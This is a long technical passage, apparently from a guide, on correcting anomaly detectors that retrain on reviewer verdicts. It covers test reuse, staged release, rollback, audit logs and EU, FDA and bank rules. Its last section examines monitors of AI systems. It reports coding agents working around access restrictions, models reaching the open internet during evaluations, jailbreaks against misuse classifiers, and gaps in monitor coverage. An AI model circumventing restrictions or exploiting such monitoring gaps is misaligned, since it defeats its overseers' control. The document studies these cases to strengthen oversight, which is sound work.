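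The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a joint project, begun in December 2020, that produced some of those extensions. To deal with drift, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a system that learns from recent results how readily to approve updates. The system can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, its average loss stays within a small margin of that penalty. In simulations, it declined more often when performance drops were common and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. It needs correct labels for a random sample of cases in every period, which takes a lot of labelling when only one event in 10,000 is an intrusion. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision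 of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies continuous adjustment of a model's predictions, also with performance guarantees.

### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the login monitor's team tries 20 versions of an update and keeps the one that scores best on the regression set. Part of that score is luck, even though no test case entered the training data. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of updates that improved the validation score were no better on new data. The figure was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

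Sunaryono's team chooses an update using two thirds of the data, tests it on the other third, and rotates the thirds. They accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This method cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testing 100 harmful candidates at the 5% level led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%.

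Limiting what developers learn from each test helps, but isn't enough. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022) simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases and learned only whether each of 50 updates had passed. Without a correction for repeated testing, the developer got at least one inferior model approved 75% of the time. On the test set, AUROC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

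The correction has to cover every update the developer might have proposed after each possible sequence of results. With 15 yes-or-no results there are 32,767 possible tests, so splitting a 10% error allowance equally leaves 0.0003% for each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues found methods that waste less of the allowance by reusing it after an approval and accounting for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation where most updates were good, the equal split approved an average of two updates, and the best new method approved 5.5.

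Fresh test cases are the simplest protection. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, generate new simulated data for every update and also shrink the error allowance each time. Update number r gets a share of the lifetime allowance δ equal to

6δ / (π²r²)

and these shares add up to δ however many updates follow. With a lifetime allowance of 5%, the first update gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Sun and colleagues tested this on AI systems that analyse drug studies and product trials and that kept changing. The rate of false positive conclusions stayed below the 5% target, whereas without the checks it reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. The guarantee covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate.

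For the login monitor, the team should split its regression set in two. Developers can study every negative flip in one half. Someone else keeps the other half hidden from them, reports only pass or fail, and regularly adds new intrusions, including seeded attacks and intrusions the monitor missed. Examples of rare types lose their value as a test soonest, because 15 hijacked sessions are hard to replace.

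An error allowance limits the chance of a wrong decision, but it doesn't stop permitted losses from adding up. If the rule permits a loss of 1 point per update, a team can correctly approve ten updates that each lose 0.8 points, for a total loss of 8 points. The team therefore also needs the fixed reference.

### Running silently beside the old detector

Once an update has passed, the old and new versions score the same live events, but only the old one raises alerts. Their accuracy can differ only on events where they disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this to reduce labelling. If two versions disagree on 0.5% of cases, their error rates can't differ by more than 0.5 points, so a team that tolerates a 1-point difference needs no labels. When the disagreement is larger than the team's tolerance, people label a sample of the cases where the versions disagree.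 In tests that needed labels, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases at random.

The shortcut without labels is dangerous when anomalies are rare. In the earlier example, the two versions of the login monitor each raise 1,080 alerts a day and share 900 of them, so they disagree on only 0.036% of events. Yet the 180 alerts the new version dropped could include all 80 intrusions the old one caught. The team therefore has to review the disagreements and count intrusions separately. Reviewers already see the alerts that only the old version raised, and checking a random third of those that only the new version raised adds five hours a day.

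Small losses take a long time to detect. If 8% of intrusions change from caught to missed or the reverse, as in the earlier test on 400 cases, the team would need about seven weeks for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss of recall. A silent run also can't show which intrusions both versions miss, how reviewers respond to the new alerts, or how attackers adapt.

### Release to a small share, then to everyone

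Next, the new version takes over for perhaps 5% of accounts, chosen at random. The team should move each account entirely, since splitting one person's events between versions would make the results hard to interpret. This stage can reveal practical problems, such as alerts that reviewers can't understand or a fault that locks employees out, while few people are affected.

Running the new version on 5% of accounts reveals little about its recall, because those accounts produce only about five intrusions a day. If hijacked sessions are as common in live traffic as in the regression set, the team would see about one a week. The old version can keep raising alerts for these accounts too, to protect them. That adds only about nine alerts a day, or 45 minutes of review.

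Full release shows the real workload and exposes the new version to every kind of account. It also removes the comparison group, so the old version should keep running silently for a while. The team should write down in advance what will make it go back:

| Signal | Typical delay | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores | Minutes | Any failure that lasts ten minutes |
| Number of alerts | An hour | More than double or less than half the usual number for that hour |
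| Intrusions that only the old version flagged | A day | One on the must-catch list, or 20 more in a week than only the new version flagged |
| Reports of missed intrusions | Weeks or months | Clearly more than the old version had after the same time |

A sudden fall in alerts deserves as much attention as a rise, since it may mean the monitor has stopped detecting something. The limit of 20 corresponds to a loss of nearly 3 points of recall, and two equally good versions would reach it by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. Tighter limits cause needless reversals. If the days are independent, a daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Balachandran's method avoids this because its error limit holds however often the team checks. The method raised no false alarms in 2,406 test runs with harmless updates. Its guarantee weakens under drift, however.

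Late reports can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose people eventually report 28 of the intrusions that the old version missed in a typical fortnight, but only a quarter of those reports arrive within two weeks of the login. An equally good new version would have at most seven reports after its first fortnight. The team should compare that count with the old version's count at the same point, not with the final 28. The team can reverse an update based on early signals, but it should keep the old version ready for long enough to account for late reports. For example, a month is too short if investigations often trace breaches to logins three months earlier.

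### Restoring an old version

To go back to version 4.2, the team needs the exact version it tested, not one retrained on the same data. The saved copy has to include the model, the threshold, the exceptions, any stored examples and the code that calculates the inputs. If version 4.3 changed how the monitor counts night logins, running the old model on the new counts would give wrong scores.

Restoring an earlier version is fast, but it discards everything learned since, including corrections that were right. If version 4.3 had learned to catch a new attack, version 4.2 will miss it again. The team can catch that attack with a temporary hand-written rule. It should also run version 4.2 on all events from when version 4.3 was live, and review any alerts that version 4.3 did not raise.

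### Removing one bad verdict

A reversal doesn't remove a bad verdict from the records, so the next retraining will learn from it again. It may not even remove it from the detector. Suppose a repaired version 4.3 and two later versions go live a week apart, each built by updating the one before:

| Version | Built from | Verdicts used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4.1 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 4.3 | 4.2 | 1 to 57,560 |
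| 4.4 | 4.3 | 1 to 65,120 |
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 1 to 72,680 |

The team then discovers that verdict 52,310 was wrong. A reviewer had marked a login with a stolen password as normal. Restoring version 4.4 wouldn't help, because version 4.3 had already learned from that verdict and version 4.4 inherited the effect. Restoring version 4.2 would remove the effect, but the detector would also lose what it learned from the other 22,679 verdicts since then.

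An ordered log lets the team remove only verdict 52,310. Each entry has a number and never changes. To withdraw a verdict, someone adds a new entry that cancels it and gives the reason. The team then starts from version 4.2 and repeats the three updates in order, leaving out verdict 52,310. If the team instead retrains the monitor from scratch for each update, one new training run without the verdict is enough. Either way, the new version has to pass the same tests as any other.

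The repeated updates should use the same settings and random starting values. It's also worth rebuilding version 4.5 with the bad verdict included. If that copy doesn't match the original, the records are incomplete. If it does, any difference between the rebuilds with and without the verdict comes from the verdict. One verdict among thousands may have little effect, but the same procedure works for removing all the verdicts from a compromised reviewer account, where the effect could be large.

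The team must also look for copies of the mislabelled login in any replay buffer, store of normal examples or set used to choose the threshold. If the regression set includes it as a normal case, earlier tests counted a failure to flag it as correct. A model distilled from an affected version can inherit the effect of the wrong label even if that label is not in its own training data.

### Alerts that never fired

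Even a perfect rebuild can't recover verdicts that reviewers never gave. While live, versions 4.3 to 4.5 may have scored similar intrusions too low to raise alerts, in which case nobody judged them. Reviewers may also have closed other alerts because the scores looked low, and those verdicts need another review with the scores hidden.

The team should therefore run the rebuilt version on all events since version 4.3 went live. If it flags 40 logins a day that the live versions did not flag, three weeks of events will produce 840 extra alerts, which will take 70 hours to review. Reviewers should start with sessions that are still open and accounts with access to sensitive systems, since an intruder may still be inside. The team then logs their verdicts for the next update.

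This search only works for events whose logs still exist. If wrong verdicts usually take three months to discover, a team that deletes its logs after 30 days can correct the detector but can't find most of the intrusions the detector missed in the meantime.

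## Keeping records and meeting legal requirements

A good audit trail lets an outsider find out which version of a detector made a decision, which verdicts shaped that version, who approved it and on what evidence. The outsider might be an auditor, a regulator or a lawyer for someone the decision harmed. The records have to be clear and complete enough to use without help from the engineers who built the version, because they may have left by the time anyone asks.

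The login monitor's team needs six kinds of record:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision log | The inputs, score, threshold and version for every event, and any exception that applied |
| Verdict log | Numbered verdicts, with later entries that withdraw some of them |
| Build record | The parent version, verdicts, other data, code, settings and random starting values behind each version |
| Test report | Results against the reference version, and the exact cases in the test |
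| Approval | Who accepted the version, when, under which written rule, and any condition they waived |
| Release history | Which version, threshold and exceptions applied to which accounts at each moment |

The decision log has to include unflagged events, since someone may complain that the detector failed to raise an alert. At 50 numbers per event, a million events a day take up about 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year. The release history matters because two versions make decisions at the same time during a trial on 5% of accounts, and because people can change a threshold or add an exception without building a new version.

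### Tracing one disputed alert

Suppose an intruder with a sales manager's stolen password copies a customer list. A customer sues, claiming that the company ignored an alert and then trained its monitor to ignore similar logins. The alert is the one behind verdict 52,310, which a reviewer wrongly recorded as normal. An auditor works through the records:

1. In the decision log, version 4.2 gave the login a score of 0.86 against a threshold of 0.80 and raised an alert. The auditor runs the saved copy of version 4.2 on the saved inputs and gets 0.86 again.
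2. In the verdict log, the reviewer closed the alert after four minutes. The reviewer had checked the device register but had not phoned the sales manager. A later entry withdraws the verdict.
3. The intruder logged in again two weeks later. Version 4.4 gave that login 0.77, so there was no alert. The build record for version 4.4 lists verdicts 1 to 65,120, which include the wrong one.
4. The head of security approved version 4.4 after reading a test report in which recall on stolen passwords fell from 120 to 117 of 160 past cases. That is a loss of 1.9 percentage points, and the written rule allowed 3.
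5. An engineer rebuilds versions 4.3 and 4.4 without verdict 52,310. The second login now scores 0.78.

The customer is right about the ignored alert but mostly wrong about the training, because the second login would have stayed below the threshold anyway. Version 4.2 gives that login a score of 0.83, so something else in the two updates lowered the score. The auditor can look for the cause by asking for rebuilds that leave out other groups of verdicts.

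If somebody had changed the threshold by hand that week without logging it, the auditor could reproduce the score but could not tell why the monitor did or didn't raise an alert.

### What hashes, append-only logs and signatures prove

The customer's lawyer will also ask whether anyone edited the records after the lawsuit began. A hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a file, helps to answer this. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. If the saved copy of version 4.2 still has the hash that the team recorded on release day, the file has not changed since then.

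An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or remove them. The team can make tampering visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If someone alters entry 52,310, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 52,311. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the team should send the latest hash to an outside party each day. If someone then rewrote an entry more than a day old, the recalculated hashes would not match the outside party's copy.

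A digital signature ties a file to a person. The head of security signs version 4.4 with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

| Safeguard | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | This file is identical to the one the team hashed | Who made the file, and whether it works |
| Append-only log with outside copies | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since the last outside copy | Whether the entries were true, and whether someone left an event out |
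| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | Whether that person read the test report, and whether someone had stolen the key |

Verdict 52,310 would pass all of these checks, because the reviewer did record "normal" at that time and from that account, and nobody altered the entry. The safeguards preserve a verdict whether or not it is correct. Only a second review or outside evidence, such as a call to the sales manager, can show that this one was wrong.

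### Keeping old cases and deleting personal data

Replay, regression sets and audits depend on old cases, but login records are personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep identifiable data no longer than their purposes need, and it gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as legal claims. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, restates that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two specific articles. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

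"We might need it for training" is a weak reason to keep everything. A team has a better case if it gives each kind of data its own purpose and time limit. For the login monitor, a schedule might look like this, though the law doesn't set these periods:

| Data | Kept for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every scored event | 6 months | Finding intrusions that come to light late |
| A sample of normal events, with codes instead of names | 15 months | Replay that covers every quarter-end |
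| Confirmed intrusions | Until a yearly review finds no further need | Regression set and replay |
| Build records, approvals and hashes | As long as any later version is in use | Audit |

Replacing names with codes lowers the risk, but the data stays personal as long as the company can link the codes back to people.

Suppose a former employee makes a valid request for the company to erase 12 logins that are in the replay buffer. If those were the buffer's only examples of logins from a particular office, the detector may forget that pattern at the next update. Before deleting the 12 logins, the team should look for similar ones by other people, and it should then test the next version on that kind of case. If the detector works by storing normal examples, the erased records may be part of the detector itself. Deleting them would then change its scores immediately, so the team should test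 the deletion like any other update.

Erasing a case from the buffer doesn't remove its influence from detector versions that have already learned from it, and the team can no longer rebuild those versions exactly. The build record should therefore state when the team deleted the case and on what legal ground, so that a later auditor doesn't mistake the gap for tampering.

Personal data is harder to erase if it is stored in an append-only log. The team can store each case elsewhere and put only a hash of it in the log. An outsider could guess a simple entry, such as an email address, and compare hashes, so the team should add a long random number to each case before hashing it. Deleting the case and its random number then leaves the log intact without revealing whom the case was about.

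The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The amended Act lets developers use it to find and correct bias when nothing else works, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A team that used ethnicity data to check for unfair false alarms therefore couldn't keep it in the regression set to test every later update.

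### Getting planned changes approved in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the FDA, which is a slow way to update a hospital alarm that learns from new cases. The manufacturer can instead describe certain changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

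The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) dates from August 2025. It is guidance, so it recommends how to write a plan but doesn't bind manufacturers. An authorised plan has more force. The law firm King & Spalding, in *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, notes that it becomes part of the device's marketing authorisation. A plan has three parts, shown here with invented entries for an alarm that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate:

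| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Retrain once a year on new cases, using the same inputs, to keep up with changes in care |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will build, test and release the change | Test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and reject any version that loses more than 2 points of recall |
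| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Treatment can hide a correct prediction, so reviewers label cases from patients' charts |

The manufacturer has to set the limits in the protocol before seeing the results, as with the login monitor's written acceptance rule. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains that if a plan covers several changes, the FDA recommends a table linking each one to the relevant parts of the protocol. The FDA's guidance on AI devices also asks manufacturers to compare the modified device with the unmodified one and to consider the combined effect of all changes. These checks give some protection against bio-creep, in which a series of small permitted losses adds up.

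A plan can cover only some of the changes that retraining might produce. According to King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft for all medical devices called for plans to include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A summary by The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that a plan can't cover: fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, and most changes that need new clinical data. The hospital alarm's manufacturer could therefore plan a yearly retraining for adults, but would need a new submission to use the alarm on children. A retrained version that failed the protocol's tests would also fall outside the plan.

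A login monitor isn't a medical device, so none of this applies to it. Its team could still use the same format to get a senior manager's approval for routine monthly updates. Anything the plan doesn't describe would need a separate decision.

### Which detectors are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and assessing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that come under Annex I, such as medical devices.

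The intended purpose of an Annex III system determines whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, so a company can't avoid the rules just by having someone check every alert. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark.

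Here is how the rules probably apply to some common detectors:

| Detector | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud monitor | Probably not | Annex III covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Login monitor used only for security | Probably not | The draft guidelines leave pure cybersecurity systems out of the critical-infrastructure category |
| Login monitor also used to assess staff | Probably | Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour |
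| Camera that finds scratches on toothbrushes | No | The amended Act excludes quality control unrelated to safety |
| Detector that shuts down a water plant at dangerous pressure | Probably | It is a safety component in the supply of water |
| Hospital alarm for deteriorating patients | Usually | It is medical software that normally needs an outside assessment |

The two entries for the login monitor could describe the same software. If managers start using its alerts in performance reviews, its purpose changes even if its weights stay the same. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.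 A monitor that evaluates each employee's habits would therefore have trouble qualifying.

Under the amendments, a detector used for factory inspection is a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, so a camera that checks brake parts might count but one that checks toothbrushes would not. The amendments also exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

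Most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin won't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to be careful about updates, because a single redesign could bring an old detector under the full rules. Adding new inputs and a new kind of network looks like a significant change, while correcting one stored example does not. The amendments set no measure for retraining that falls between these two.

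### What the Act requires of a detector that learns from feedback

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers (the organisations that supply and use a system) must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these rules in the amended text.

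This falls well short of the audit trail described above. A company could log every score for six months and still be unable to tell which verdicts shaped the detector version that produced those scores. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes or signatures either. The Act separately requires technical documentation of where training data came from and how people labelled it, but not a list of the verdicts behind each version.

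Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Reviewers who defer to a detector in this way confirm false alarms as anomalies, which adds wrong labels to the retraining data.

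Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hiding the detector's score for a random half of alerts would show whether reviewers still defer to the score after being warned about the bias, but Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

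Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any feedback loops that remain. The article doesn't name any method, but blind review, independent evidence and random checks of unflagged cases are all plausible ways to do this. Article 15(5) also requires protection, where appropriate, against people who try to manipulate the training data, which would include submitting false verdicts.

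It is unclear whether these rules on continued learning cover a detector that a team retrains by hand. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That clearly fits a monitor whose weights change after every verdict, but it might not fit one that stays fixed until engineers release a new version. Contaminated labels can affect both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can shift the distribution of its later inputs, and that can happen on any training schedule. A careful team would therefore apply Article 15(4) to both kinds of monitor.

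### When an update needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The July amendments did not change this paragraph.

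A team that retrains by hand may not need that exception. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the first assessment of a high-risk login monitor covered monthly retraining on verdicts, with the same inputs and a written acceptance rule, an update within those limits shouldn't be a substantial modification, even if the monitor doesn't "continue to learn". Using the monitor to decide whom to promote would be a substantial modification if the assessment covered only its use for security and discipline.

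These provisions resemble the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA reviews a plan before authorising it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the first outsider to examine the planned changes may be an authority investigating a complaint. The provider should write down in advance how far recall may fall, since a plan that only promises "periodic retraining" would be hard to defend.

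### Fraud detectors in American banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. Compliance manuals that cite either document are out of date.

The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

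A fraud detector that learns from data fits the guidance's definition of a model, but purely rule-based software with no statistical theory does not. A bank could therefore validate its detector thoroughly without anyone reviewing the hand-written exceptions that suppress its alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that exceptions can gradually narrow what a system detects, so a bank should include them in the same review.

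The guidance describes several practices that bear on feedback:

- Independent experts challenge the model, and they have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.
- The bank normally validates a model before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.
- Staff compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and monitor its performance over time.
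- The bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents recommendations, responses and exceptions.

Comparing outputs with outcomes is difficult for fraud because blocked payments leave no outcome. Under the guidance, the bank chooses the method, so the validators should ask how the bank estimates errors among blocked and unflagged payments.

The agencies also recommend assessing risk across models that share data or assumptions. If one fraud detector's blocked payments are missing from another's training data, a bank that validates each detector separately could miss the problem. Banks that buy a detector may not get its code or training data, but the agencies still expect them to understand its design and monitor its results.

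The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider it too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not an AI agent that reads and closes the model's alerts, even if the agent's decisions later become the model's training labels. The agencies leave each bank to choose controls for such systems through its own risk management. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Until there are specific rules, a bank should at least record which verdicts came from an agent and which from a person, so that it can remove the agent's verdicts if they prove wrong.

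## Correcting the monitors that watch AI systems

Companies that build large AI models run detectors on their models' conversations and actions, and people review some of the flags. These detectors have the same problems as the login monitor, but worse, because serious cases are rarer and the models change every few months.

A misuse classifier looks for users who want harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. It can stop a reply while the model is still writing it, so a false alarm denies an answer to someone with an innocent question. Other monitors check the conduct of the model itself when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands and editing files. These agent monitors search its sessions for actions that nobody authorised, and a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

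The same session can be normal for the misuse classifier and an anomaly for the agent monitor. This happens, for example, when an honest user asks for a routine repair and the agent gets around an access restriction to do it. A company should therefore record whether each verdict is about the user's misuse or the agent's behavior.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents, as summarised in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results, within 30 minutes of the session's end. The model assigns a category and a severity, and people see only the sessions that look suspicious.

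In five months the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed these alerts. They averaged about seven a day, compared with 1,080 from the login monitor, which was few enough that OpenAI could have two people judge each one independently. The published summary doesn't include the number of milder alerts or how many of the 1,000 were correct.

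Reviewers' findings led to changes. In one case, OpenAI concluded that the agent's standing instructions had encouraged it to work around a restriction, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop. The new instructions corrected the agent but left the monitor unchanged. OpenAI also mentions updates to "related safeguards", but doesn't say whether it uses reviewers' verdicts to train the monitor or revise its instructions.

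The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and some they hadn't. This is encouraging but weak evidence about recall, because employees report only what they happen to notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

Coverage is separate from recall, and the published figures for it differ widely. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week study inside the company that began on July 21. Rein works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Kaufman at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal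 AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

The two figures may not count the same traffic, since OpenAI's was for coding agents. The later estimate also applies to the system only through July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Out of 10 million sessions, the March figure would leave fewer than 10,000 unmonitored, while the later range would leave between 600,000 and 2.5 million. If serious cases are spread evenly, a monitor with 90% recall that covers 75% of sessions catches only 67.5% of them. Correcting the monitor cannot help it catch cases in sessions it doesn't cover, so a team should report coverage and recall separately.

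### Two generations of Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic has published more about how failures changed its detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which used one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's replies. The researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate example conversations from them, and trained the classifiers on those examples. They can adapt the classifiers to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new data.

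Feedback can therefore change a rule instead of a single label. If reviewers find that the classifier refuses ordinary chemistry homework, one new rule can produce thousands of harmless examples. But a badly written rule can also mislabel thousands of examples.

Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. It left the classifiers unchanged that week and planned to use the results in later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports more than 300,000 conversations and one attack method that worked on all eight forbidden questions. The software that graded the answers also made mistakes, and a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

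In an earlier test, a fault in the surrounding software looked like a classifier failure. The software kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. If a team had recorded this as a miss, they would have retrained the classifier on a case it had already got right.

Further testing exposed two families of attack that the first generation handled badly. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, part of the weakness came from judging requests and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. This raised computing costs by half, so they went on to develop a two-stage system:

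1. A probe scores every exchange. It is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

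Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. But the probe alone clears the other 94.5% of exchanges, so any harmful ones among them never reach the second stage. The detector therefore has its own selective labels, since the second stage judges only the exchanges that the probe flags. Sending a random 1% of the cleared exchanges to the second stage could reveal misses and would add only about a sixth to that stage's work.

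### How far false refusals fell

Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87% between the generations, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The published figures support a smaller improvement:

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 measurement | 0.38% (increase over no classifier) | 3,800 |
| First-generation design, 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 730 |
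| One classifier reading both sides | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The 0.38% increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and wasn't statistically significant. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the 2026 figure for the older design. It refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs, but has an eighth of the computing overhead of the more efficient one.

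Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate by running the final system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, so some of the flags may have been correct.

The improvement in catching attacks is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the final system. At the older design's failure rate, they would have expected between three and four in the second test. If the two systems were equally good and the failures independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing. The final system may well be better, but the tests produced too few failures to be sure.

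### Five hundred false flags and almost nothing to find

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges raises 500 false flags per million. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. If the million exchanges include two serious cases and the classifier flags both, only 0.4% of its flags are correct.

Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose reviewers know of three serious cases and the classifier caught two. Estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%.

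*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. At a 0.05% false flag rate, a search that size would produce about 240,000 false flags. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so they may be closer to one independent example than to four. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise that partner's test environment instead of the behaviour.

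OpenAI's monitor has raised no highest-severity alerts, which could mean either that no such cases occurred or that the monitor missed them all. Random checks of unflagged sessions can't settle which, because if one session in a million contained such a case, 100 checks a day would find one about every 27 years.

One alternative is to compare a detector with a stronger one. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation after it replies and assigns a priority for human review. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. That is about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which would be far too many if each flag caused a refusal, but may be workable when reviewers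 start with the highest priorities.

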